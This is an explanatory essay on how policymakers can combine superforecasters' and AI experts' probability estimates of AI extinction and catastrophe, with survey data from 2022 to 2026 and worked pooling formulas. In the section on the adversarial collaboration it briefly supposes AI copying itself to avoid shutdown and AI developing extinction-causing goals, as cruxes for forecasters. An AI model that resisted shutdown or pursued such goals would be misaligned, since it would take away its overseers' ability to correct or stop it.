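# How policymakers should combine superforecasters' and domain experts' estimates of AI extinction risk

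## What did the two groups estimate, and what does combining them mean?

Policymakers can start estimating the risk of floods and epidemics by counting past cases. There are no past cases of artificial intelligence (AI) wiping out humanity, so any probability for that event comes from people's judgement, and informed people disagree. In 2022 the organisers of a forecasting tournament asked two groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median (middle) answer was 0.38% among generalists with a record of accurate forecasts and 3% among AI specialists, about eight times as high. A government that wants to use these figures has to decide what to do about the difference.

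### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute, which the economist Ezra Karger runs with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said the idea arose because the estimates then in use came mostly from single authors, notably a table of personal estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Definitions were also inconsistent. "AI risk" could mean anything from AI annoying people to AI killing everyone, so the team spent about six months on definitions.

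Half of the participants were superforecasters, generalists whose forecasts were very accurate in Tetlock's earlier tournaments. The questions in those tournaments covered topics such as foreign elections and the price of gold, and most concerned the next year or two.

The other half were domain experts, whom the organisers recruited for their knowledge of AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change. "Expert" is a looser label than "superforecaster". About 500 people applied, research assistants judged who counted as an expert, and Karger calls the result a convenience sample of people willing to give four months to the exercise. *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 Astral Codex Ten blog post, quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters. He met only a small fraction of the participants but noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Selection may also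 have affected the superforecaster group, because three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part since they thought the experts were simply wrong about these risks.

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute about its AI results, reverses the two numbers, but the table in the same post shows that 88 superforecasters answered the AI extinction question, so there must have been more than 80. Most of the experts worked on subjects other than AI, and the 3% figure comes from 29 AI specialists.

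The tournament ran in four stages. Participants first forecast alone and in private. The organisers then formed separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and asked everyone to revise their forecasts. In the third stage, they merged teams of the two kinds so that superforecasters and experts had to consider each other's arguments. In the last stage, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Everyone answered the core questions about existential risk, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. Participants also wrote some five million words explaining their forecasts.

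Paying people for accuracy was harder. For questions that would resolve soon, the institute held money back to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters can expect to earn most by stating what they believe. To reward persuasion, it paid cash to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Bonuses would not work for accuracy about 2100, because a small payment 78 years away motivates nobody, and nobody would be left to collect it if extinction occurred. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already described the problem as one of extreme stakes and slow feedback.

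As a substitute, the organisers asked each participant to give an estimate and then guess what the superforecasters and the experts would answer. They scored the guesses, a method they call reciprocal scoring. The idea is that the best way to guess what careful people will conclude is to work through the evidence as they would. Karger described one test of the method to Rodriguez and Harris, with 1,500 members of the public in three groups of 500. One group forecast without any reward for accuracy, another earned money for being right, and the last earned money for matching a panel of superforecasters. The two groups with incentives did about equally well, and both beat the first. That is encouraging, but the test used short-run questions with known answers, and applying its results to forecasts for 2100 is a large extrapolation. Hadshar presents the long-run forecasts as incentivised. Karger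 says more precisely that the headline figures are people's own beliefs, which earned them nothing directly, and that the incentive applied to the guesses about others.

### What they estimated

The organisers asked about two outcomes. AI extinction means that AI reduces the human population to below 5,000, so the term includes outcomes in which a few villages survive. AI catastrophe means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Astral Codex Ten points out that the Black Death killed a larger share of humanity but took decades, which is too slow to meet this time limit. The final medians were as follows.

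| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction (population below 5,000) | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe (over 10% of humanity dead within five years) | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Mixing up the two outcomes would overstate the experts' extinction estimate by a factor of four and the superforecasters' by a factor of more than five. The table also shows that the size of the gap between the groups depends on the date and on how the gap is measured. The experts' estimate of extinction risk is 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030 but only eight times as high by 2100, while the difference grows from about 0.02 percentage points to 2.6.

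Experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters about most things. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. But both groups gave about 0.004% for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, where there is a physical record to reason from. A general habit of inflating small probabilities therefore can't fully explain the experts' higher estimates.

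Debate did little to close the gap between the two groups on AI. In the private first stage, the median estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100 was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end, the gap had fallen from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the ratio from 12 to about 8. Karger puts little weight even on this convergence, since AI news during those months may have changed people's estimates as much as the debate did. Dropout also complicates the comparison. According to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, 51% of experts left before the end, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants were looking for evidence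 to confirm their views, which is easier when no result will soon prove them wrong. Because the groups still disagreed, whoever uses their estimates has to decide how to combine them.

### Probability, odds and medians

A probability for an event that can happen only once expresses a degree of belief. Someone who puts the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% thinks it is about as likely as drawing the one marked ball from an urn of 33. For someone who puts it at 0.38%, the urn would hold about 263 balls.

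Odds carry the same information in another form. They are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

The superforecasters' odds are 0.0038 / 0.9962, or about 1 to 262, and the experts' are 0.03 / 0.97, or about 1 to 32. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again. Odds and probabilities are nearly equal when the chances are this small, but they differ more as the chances rise. For example, a probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 99% is odds of 99. The distinction matters because one common way of combining forecasts averages the odds and another averages the probabilities.

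The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted. For the 29 experts it is the fifteenth answer, and for the 88 superforecasters it is halfway between the forty-fourth and forty-fifth. It doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, so if an expert had raised their estimate from 50% to 99%, the experts' median would still be 3%. The median also hides the spread of individual answers within each group, which was much wider than the gap between the two medians.

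Each of the two figures already combines many people's views. The median of all 117 people would fall between 0.38% and 3%, but where it fell would depend partly on how many people the organisers recruited for each group. They recruited three superforecasters for every AI expert, and that ratio isn't evidence about which group is right.

### Why anyone wants a single number

Many government processes can use only one estimate of a risk's probability. A government risk register, which ranks hazards by likelihood and impact, typically gives each hazard one place on the likelihood scale. Budgets and cost-benefit tests multiply a harm by its probability. With a world population of 8 billion, the superforecasters' figure implies about 30 million expected deaths from AI extinction by 2100, and the experts' figure implies about 240 million. Any programme expected to remove a fixed share of the risk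 therefore looks eight times better value on the experts' figure.

In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy weighs the benefits of scientific progress against the possible dangers of new technology, using estimates of the danger from the tournament. Luisa Rodriguez, who had also interviewed Clancy, told Karger that the choice between the superforecasters' and the experts' forecasts made a very large difference to the results.

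Karger thinks the ratio between the two estimates matters when someone multiplies probabilities by costs, while the difference in percentage points matters when the aim is to keep a risk under some ceiling. If the ceiling were 1%, the superforecasters' estimate would fall below it and the experts' would exceed it.

Karger also gives a more basic reason to write a number down. Legislators who hold hearings on AI risk already assume that the risk is big enough to matter, but they rarely say what figure they have in mind, and others can dispute a published figure. The Federal Reserve has used surveys of expected inflation in this way for decades. But officials may reasonably distrust a number that comes without an explanation, and Karger concedes that policymakers find it easier to rely on analysts who can explain the mechanism than on a figure from a group of strangers.

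### What a policymaker could do with the pair

The obvious way to combine the estimates is to pool them into a single number with a formula. The ordinary average of 0.38% and 3% is 1.69%, while a geometric average of the odds gives about 1.07%, so anyone who pools them also has to choose a formula. Karger is wary of pooling at all, because an average suggests that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates. Nobody knows that it does, and both could be too high or both too low.

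Equal weighting is also a choice, and a policymaker might prefer to give one group more weight. Giving the superforecasters three-quarters of the weight lowers the ordinary average to about 1.0%, while giving the experts three-quarters raises it to about 2.3%. Past accuracy is the natural basis for such weights, but here it gives little reason to favor either group. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 tournament questions with known outcomes.

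Deference means adopting one group's figure unchanged. The case for deferring to the superforecasters is their proven accuracy, at least in ordinary times and over short periods. The case for the experts is that AI may be changing too fast for anyone outside the field to follow. Rodriguez admitted that she had expected to trust the superforecasters but drifted towards the experts after seeing that the superforecasters' numbers were lower than her own. Any official would face the same temptation, so a rule for deference is much more useful if officials choose it before seeing the estimates.

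Policymakers can instead keep the estimates separate, report "0.38% to 3%", and evaluate each decision with both figures, as Karger favours. If a policy passes its test on both figures, or fails on both, the disagreement doesn't matter for that policy. If the result differs, the analyst should say that the recommendation depends on which group one believes. This approach can't decide those cases. Readers can also easily mistake the range for limits on the true risk, when it only runs from one group's median to the other's.

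Finally, a government could act on the disagreement itself. Economists use "ambiguity" to mean uncertainty about which probability is right, as opposed to a gamble at known odds, and some argue that it justifies extra caution. It may also justify paying for research, or looking for measures that both sides would support anyway. Some evidence suggests that such measures exist. Hadshar reports that when the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when asked, after the tournament, to divide $50 billion as if starting from zero. But none of these questions involved weighing AI against hospitals or schools, which a finance ministry has to do.

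## How far apart are the estimates in 2026, between groups and within them?

The 2022 medians of 0.38% and 3% predate ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions roughly once a month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The institute also questions 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. On AI catastrophe, LEAP's experts and superforecasters are much closer together than the tournament's were. Other comparisons since 2022 show far wider gaps, and their size depends a good deal on whom the organisers ask and how they phrase the question.

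### The panel's estimates of AI catastrophe

In LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe, using a definition very close to the tournament's (more than 10% of humanity dead within five years). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians under slow and rapid AI progress. Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article gives both groups' overall medians.

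| Median estimate of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

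The experts' overall estimate for 2100 is about twice the superforecasters', down from nearly six times in the tournament. The pace of AI progress now makes more difference than the choice of group, because the experts' estimate for 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

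The institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62%, and the public 35%. So superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about this smaller event, and less pessimistic only about harm on the scale of 800 million deaths.

Some forecasters thought the damage would stop short of extinction because they expected earlier, smaller disasters to push governments into protective measures. A low estimate may therefore not justify doing nothing, since it may partly reflect the forecaster's assumption that governments would act.

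### Why the experts' figure fell from 12% to 5%

The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 has hardly changed since 2022, rising from 2.13% to 2.4%. The experts' median fell by more than half over the same four years, while AI advanced quickly. The two expert medians come from different sets of people, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

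The tournament's 12% came from 30 AI specialists. The organisers recruited experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity's survival. LEAP's experts are a larger group from a wider range of jobs. The change in membership probably explains much of the fall, but nobody can say how much without answers from the same experts in both years.

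*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides further evidence that the mix of experts matters. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion, one that saw AI as a tool that people can control and another that saw future AI as an agent that they might not be able to control. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. A panel with many safety researchers would therefore look far more worried than a panel of typical machine learning academics, though both could fairly call themselves panels of AI experts.

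Field's sample is weak evidence for the exact numbers. Only about 10% of the people contacted replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. The least worried respondents also knew the least about ideas from AI safety research. Learning more might make them worry more, but the pattern could also arise because people who find those ideas convincing are the most likely to study them.

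Definitions can change the figures even more. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. LEAP's median expert gave 0.3% by 2030. The definition of "catastrophic" explains most of the conflict. According to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a post about the same study of 272 experts, it could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a severe cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify.

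None of these figures is an estimate of extinction risk. LEAP's ninth wave covered catastrophe but not extinction, and its tenth, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered AI's possible benefits. The 2022 medians appear to be the most recent from a broad panel in which both groups answered the same question about AI extinction.

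In 2022, the superforecasters' median for extinction was about 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the experts' was 25%. If those proportions still held, LEAP's medians for catastrophe would imply extinction risks of about 0.4% and 1.25% by 2100, a threefold gap instead of an eightfold one. These figures are rough, because the proportions come from a different set of experts and a ratio of two medians needn't match any one person's view.

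### The groups agree about when AI will match people

In 2026 the experts do not expect powerful AI sooner than the superforecasters do, so timelines do not explain why the experts are more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on LEAP's eighth wave, from April and May. The institute described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a top-tenth professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. It asked how likely it was that most LEAP panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed.

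The median answer in both groups was 80%. Assuming it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability sooner than experts did, in 2028 rather than 2030. The two groups' forecasts of AI's overall impact on society by 2040 were almost identical.

The two groups agree on these forecasts but may both be wrong. Both groups' median forecast was that the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 would be about three and a half hours long. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had already measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes. But because the two groups now have similar timelines, including any errors, timelines can't explain much of their remaining disagreement about catastrophe,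 which must mostly be about what happens once such systems exist.

### What AI models and prominent researchers estimate

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute added forecasts from AI systems. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) puts the same questions to four leading models and takes the median of their answers. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that on 10 September the median for AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. All three are higher than the human experts' medians in LEAP, and the 2100 figure is close to what the tournament's experts said in 2022.

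The models' estimates for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). Each model's estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4 under the assumption that AI capabilities would improve faster over the next six months than that model had forecast. The estimates also change as the institute updates the dashboard. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gave the 2050 figure as less than 5% soon after the launch.

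Even if AIRO's models forecast well, they aren't independent of the two human groups, so AIRO can't settle the dispute between those groups as a neutral third party. All four models come from two companies, and they were trained on human writing that very likely includes earlier estimates of AI risk and the arguments behind them.

The highest figures in the news that month came from individuals. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express notes in *‘AI could kill all humans’* that this was his personal view, not the company's. Hubinger considers the risk from today's models low. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton then told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to International Business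 Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a long-standing AI safety researcher, as saying there is a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon, without giving a percentage.

Hubinger's figure is more than five times the 2% that LEAP's median expert gave for 2050, even though it concerns a far worse event and a deadline about 14 years earlier. But it is one person's estimate, and people with alarming estimates have more reason to publish them. Estimates from well-known people also vary very widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and Elon Musk at around 20%. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, said only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

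Reports often misstate these estimates. Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036, but The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives the date as 2030. Scribner reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, while the Forecasting Research Institute's post about AIRO gives his figure as a 25% chance of human extinction. Officials who collect such estimates need to check the event and the date against the original statement.

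Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion surveys like this can't substitute for probability estimates, because someone could reasonably hold that view whether they put the risk of extinction at 1% or 20%.

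### When the organisers chose people who disagreed

The widest gap between groups comes from a 2023 follow-up to the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes eight weeks of discussion in April and May 2023 between 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. By the end, the median skeptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%, about 170 times as high. An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

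The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by other effective altruists. The two medians are therefore a poor guide to what superforecasters and AI experts in general believe. The project is more useful for its findings on why the participants disagreed.

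Lack of effort doesn't seem to have contributed to the disagreement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The two groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely to arrive. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

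The two groups disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group expected AI to far surpass people soon afterwards, and gave 2045 as the date when it would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The skeptics' median date was 2450. The groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

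These disputes arose from different starting points. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. Concerned participants also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the skeptics did, who wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

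The organisers asked both sides to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning whether this had happened would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. A government that waits for evidence to settle the disagreement may therefore have to wait well beyond 2030.

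The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being. So much of their disagreement about 2100 was about timing and severity. Many skeptics also found even their own low estimates worryingly high.

### Selection and wording

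Selection can bias either group. People who think extinction from AI is absurd rarely make a career of studying it, so experts on the subject will tend to be worried even if the arguments are weak. In the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Superforecasters, however, were selected for their accuracy on short-run questions, where dramatic change is uncommon. Expecting little change would have worked well on those questions, but the same habit could mislead them about a technology without precedent.

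The wording of a question can have a much larger effect, at least on people who are not used to small probabilities. When the tournament's organisers asked college graduates for a percentage, the median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, or 1 in 50. They later asked people from the same sample to fill in the blank in "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median fell 600,000-fold, to 1 in 30 million, although respondents were given no new information about AI.

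The likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen. A request for a percentage suggests an answer between 1 and 99, while a list that includes a 1-in-10-million chance suggests something tiny. The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. It also gives no reason to think that 1 in 30 million was the public's real opinion and 2% a mistake.

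The experiment covered only the public. Superforecasters and experts are probably less suggestible, because superforecasters work with probabilities constantly and many of the experts had formed careful views on AI before the tournament. But the two groups' medians differ only eightfold. Asking for percentages could account for that whole difference if it raised the experts' answers by even a tiny fraction of the effect on the public and left the superforecasters' unchanged. However, the experts still gave very low percentages for some risks, such as about 0.004% for extinction from natural causes.

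### What a group median hides

Estimates vary far more within each group than between the groups. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) analysed 163 tournament participants' forecasts of AI extinction by 2100, converted to annual risks. Seven people, six of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero. Grilo excluded these answers because nobody can be infinitely confident that extinction won't happen, and suspects that the seven meant "astronomically low".

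Among the rest, the forecast at the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the one at the 5th. Converted back to the whole period until 2100, those two forecasts are 37% and about one in a million. The lowest answer was about 1 in 100 billion and the highest about 92%. Among superforecasters alone, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. The AI experts' answers varied less on this question, and all but two much lower ones ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. But for extinction by 2030, the experts' highest answer was about 10 billion times their lowest.

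Other surveys of specialists also show wide disagreement. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey of researchers on the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment (humanity survives but loses control of its future). A quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 25% or more. The median was 10%, which doesn't show how divided the field was.

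The answers are so scattered that Grilo's estimate of the typical annual risk of AI extinction varied 22-fold, from about 0.005% to 0.12%, depending on whether it was calculated as the mean, the median or the geometric mean. That is more than the eightfold difference between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. A government that uses the median by default may therefore be overlooking a choice that matters more than which group to believe.

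The median also doesn't show what people's answers depend on. LEAP's median expert estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 was 5% overall, but 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The separate figures are more useful to officials, who can change their estimate as they see how fast AI is improving. Forecasters could also give one estimate that assumes governments restrict dangerous systems and another that assumes they don't.

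## How do arithmetic and geometric pooling work?

The two usual formulas for combining the groups' estimates are arithmetic pooling, which averages the probabilities, and geometric pooling, which averages the odds by multiplying them instead of adding. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), arithmetic pooling is far more common in practice, but each formula has properties the other lacks.

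### The formulas on the running example

Let p₁ be the superforecasters' probability and p₂ the experts', with weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1. The arithmetic pool is

pooled probability = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂

With equal weights, that is half of 0.38% plus half of 3%, or 1.69%.

The geometric pool starts from the odds, o₁ and o₂:

pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

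With equal weights, geometric pooling multiplies the two odds and takes the square root. The superforecasters' odds are 0.00381 and the experts' are 0.03093. Their product is 0.000118, and its square root is 0.01086. Dividing that by 1.01086 converts it to a probability of 1.07%. Equivalently, the natural logarithms of the odds are −5.57 and −3.48, and the pooled estimate is the probability whose log odds are halfway between them, at −4.52. For larger groups, both formulas gain a term for each extra person.

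Unequal weights can matter as much as the choice of formula. Weighting each group by how many people answered (88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts) gives the superforecasters about 75% of the total weight. The arithmetic pool then falls to 1.03% and the geometric pool to 0.64%.

The gap between the formulas grows with the disagreement, as other pairs from the previous section show.

| Pair of estimates for 2100 | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool |
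|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, 2022 tournament (0.38% and 3%) | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| The same pair, weighted by headcount | 1.03% | 0.64% |
| AI catastrophe, 2026 panel (2.4% and 5%) | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Existential catastrophe, 2023 skeptics and concerned participants (0.12% and 20%) | 10.1% | 1.7% |

When both probabilities are small and one is r times the other, the arithmetic pool is about (1 + r) / (2√r) times the geometric one. The arithmetic pool is therefore about 6% higher if one estimate is double the other, and about five times as high if one estimate is 100 times the other. The choice matters much less for moderate probabilities. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives the example of a meteorologist with three weather models that put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The arithmetic pool is 35%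 and the geometric pool is 31%, and a governor would probably make the same decision with either.

### When one answer is close to zero

Suppose the experts stay at 3% but the superforecasters say 0.0038%, a hundredth of their real median. The arithmetic pool falls only from 1.69% to 1.50%, while the geometric pool falls tenfold to 0.11%. If the superforecasters say one in a billion, the arithmetic pool is still 1.50%, but the geometric pool is about 0.0006%. With equal weights, an arithmetic pool of two estimates cannot fall below half of the higher one, so it is almost the same whether the lower group thinks the event is unlikely or almost impossible.

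If anyone answers exactly zero, the geometric pool is zero, unless someone else answers 100%, in which case the formula has no answer. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, avoid this problem by defining the geometric pool only for people who give every outcome some chance. A geometric pool of the tournament's individual forecasts therefore requires dropping the seven answers of zero, as Grilo did, or replacing them with some small number, and the choice of number would affect the result.

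A zero deserves this much influence when someone has observed something that rules the outcome out. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* gives an example with two coin tosses. You see that the first toss is heads, and a friend sees that the second is tails, so together you know the sequence is heads then tails. You give zero to every sequence that starts with tails, and your friend gives zero to every sequence that ends in heads. The geometric pool therefore gives 100% to heads then tails, while the arithmetic pool gives it only a third, given the example's starting probabilities. But nobody has observed anything that rules out extinction from AI, so a zero there is only a very strong opinion.

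The geometric pool can be higher than the arithmetic pool. If one person says 0.38% and another says 99.99%, the arithmetic pool is about 50% and the geometric pool is 86%, because 99.99% is further from even odds than 0.38%.

Each formula is also vulnerable to exaggeration by a different group. Experts who wanted a higher figure could claim 30% instead of 3%, which would raise the arithmetic pool from 1.69% to 15.2% but the geometric pool only from 1.07% to 3.9%. Superforecasters who wanted a lower figure could reduce the geometric pool much more than the arithmetic one, as the 0.0038% example shows. Changing the formula doesn't seem to solve this problem. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) describes Dietrich and List's 2025 impossibility result on manipulation, in a setting that leads to the arithmetic pool, and proves another for the geometric pool under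 a different definition.

### Six forecasters and a million deaths

In 2024, the forecasting group Samotsvety used geometric pooling to combine its members' estimates of the chance that AI would directly cause more than a million deaths in any one of the next ten years. That threshold is much lower than the one for AI catastrophe, which is about 800 million deaths. The risk categories also overlapped, so a biological weapon that AI invented and an army used in a world war would count as an AI event too.

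Six people gave estimates of 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%. Their arithmetic pool is 17.3%, and Samotsvety published the geometric pool, 9.7%.

Samotsvety labelled the figure a geometric mean of probabilities, but the plain geometric mean of the six estimates is 8.7%. That isn't a usable probability, because the geometric mean of the six chances that the event *doesn't* happen is 81.2%, and the two add up to only 89.9%. Dividing both by 89.9% makes them add up to 100% and turns the 8.7% into 9.7%, exactly what pooling the odds gives.

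The forecasters' comments show how loosely they held some of these numbers. One gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrived and 20% if it didn't, or 40% overall. Another swung between 0.2% and 20%, and considered taking a geometric average of their own answers, which would give about 2%. An arithmetic average would give about 10%.

With six answers instead of two, the median and the trimmed mean can also limit the influence of extremes. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest answers and takes the ordinary average of the rest. The table shows what would have happened if the person who said 1% had given a lower answer.

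| Method | Actual answers | Lowest answer 0.001% | Lowest answer zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic pool | 17.3% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Geometric pool | 9.7% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Median | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Trimmed mean | 15.8% | 15.8% | 15.8% |

The median and the trimmed mean are safe choices if the extreme answers are likely to be typing errors or bravado, but they discard useful knowledge if the person at the extreme knows something the others don't. Neither helps with the running example, since the median of two numbers is their arithmetic mean and trimming would leave nothing.

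Very low estimates affect the geometric pool much more in Samotsvety's question about alien invasion. Three forecasters gave 0.1%, 0.0001% and 0.00000025%. Their geometric pool is 0.00014%, while the arithmetic pool would be 0.033%, about 245 times as high. One forecaster, estimating the chance that our universe is a simulation that somebody shuts down, wrote, "Unfalsifiable! I will add more zeros." Four people answered that question, so each zero that one of them added would cut the geometric pool by about 44%. It is hard to defend a method this sensitive to the number of zeros when that number is partly a matter of taste, as it may be for AI extinction by 2100.

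### Extremizing

Some forecasters take a geometric pool and then push it further from 50%. To extremize, they raise the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)^a

Analysts have tried raising pooled odds to the power of 2.5 on questions with known answers, which turns a pooled 80% into 97%. In the running example, this turns the pooled odds of 0.01086 into 0.0000123, a probability of about 0.0012%, or 1 in 81,000. That is about 1/300 of the superforecasters' median and 1/2,400 of the experts'. Even a power of 1.25 would take the result below both groups' medians. If everyone in both groups agreed on 3%, a power of 2.5 would still cut their shared estimate to 0.017%.

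A pooled estimate should sometimes fall outside the range of the individual estimates. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* describes a doctor who is 97% confident in a drug dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. The colleague's agreement should make the first doctor more confident, but every average of the two figures is below 97%. Dietrich and List make the same point about a panel of climate experts who each reach 90% from separate private evidence. Together they have more evidence than any one of them, so the group's estimate should be above 90%.

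Extremizing therefore assumes that the forecasters have independent information. It is also commonly justified by assuming that forecasters are underconfident, so their answers are closer to 50% than their evidence warrants. Neither assumption looks safe for AI extinction. The tournament's participants spent months reading each other's arguments, and Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling without amplification when people draw on the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. Analysts can measure underconfidence on questions that resolve, but they have no record of extinctions against which to check whether people who say 3% should have said 1% or 10%.

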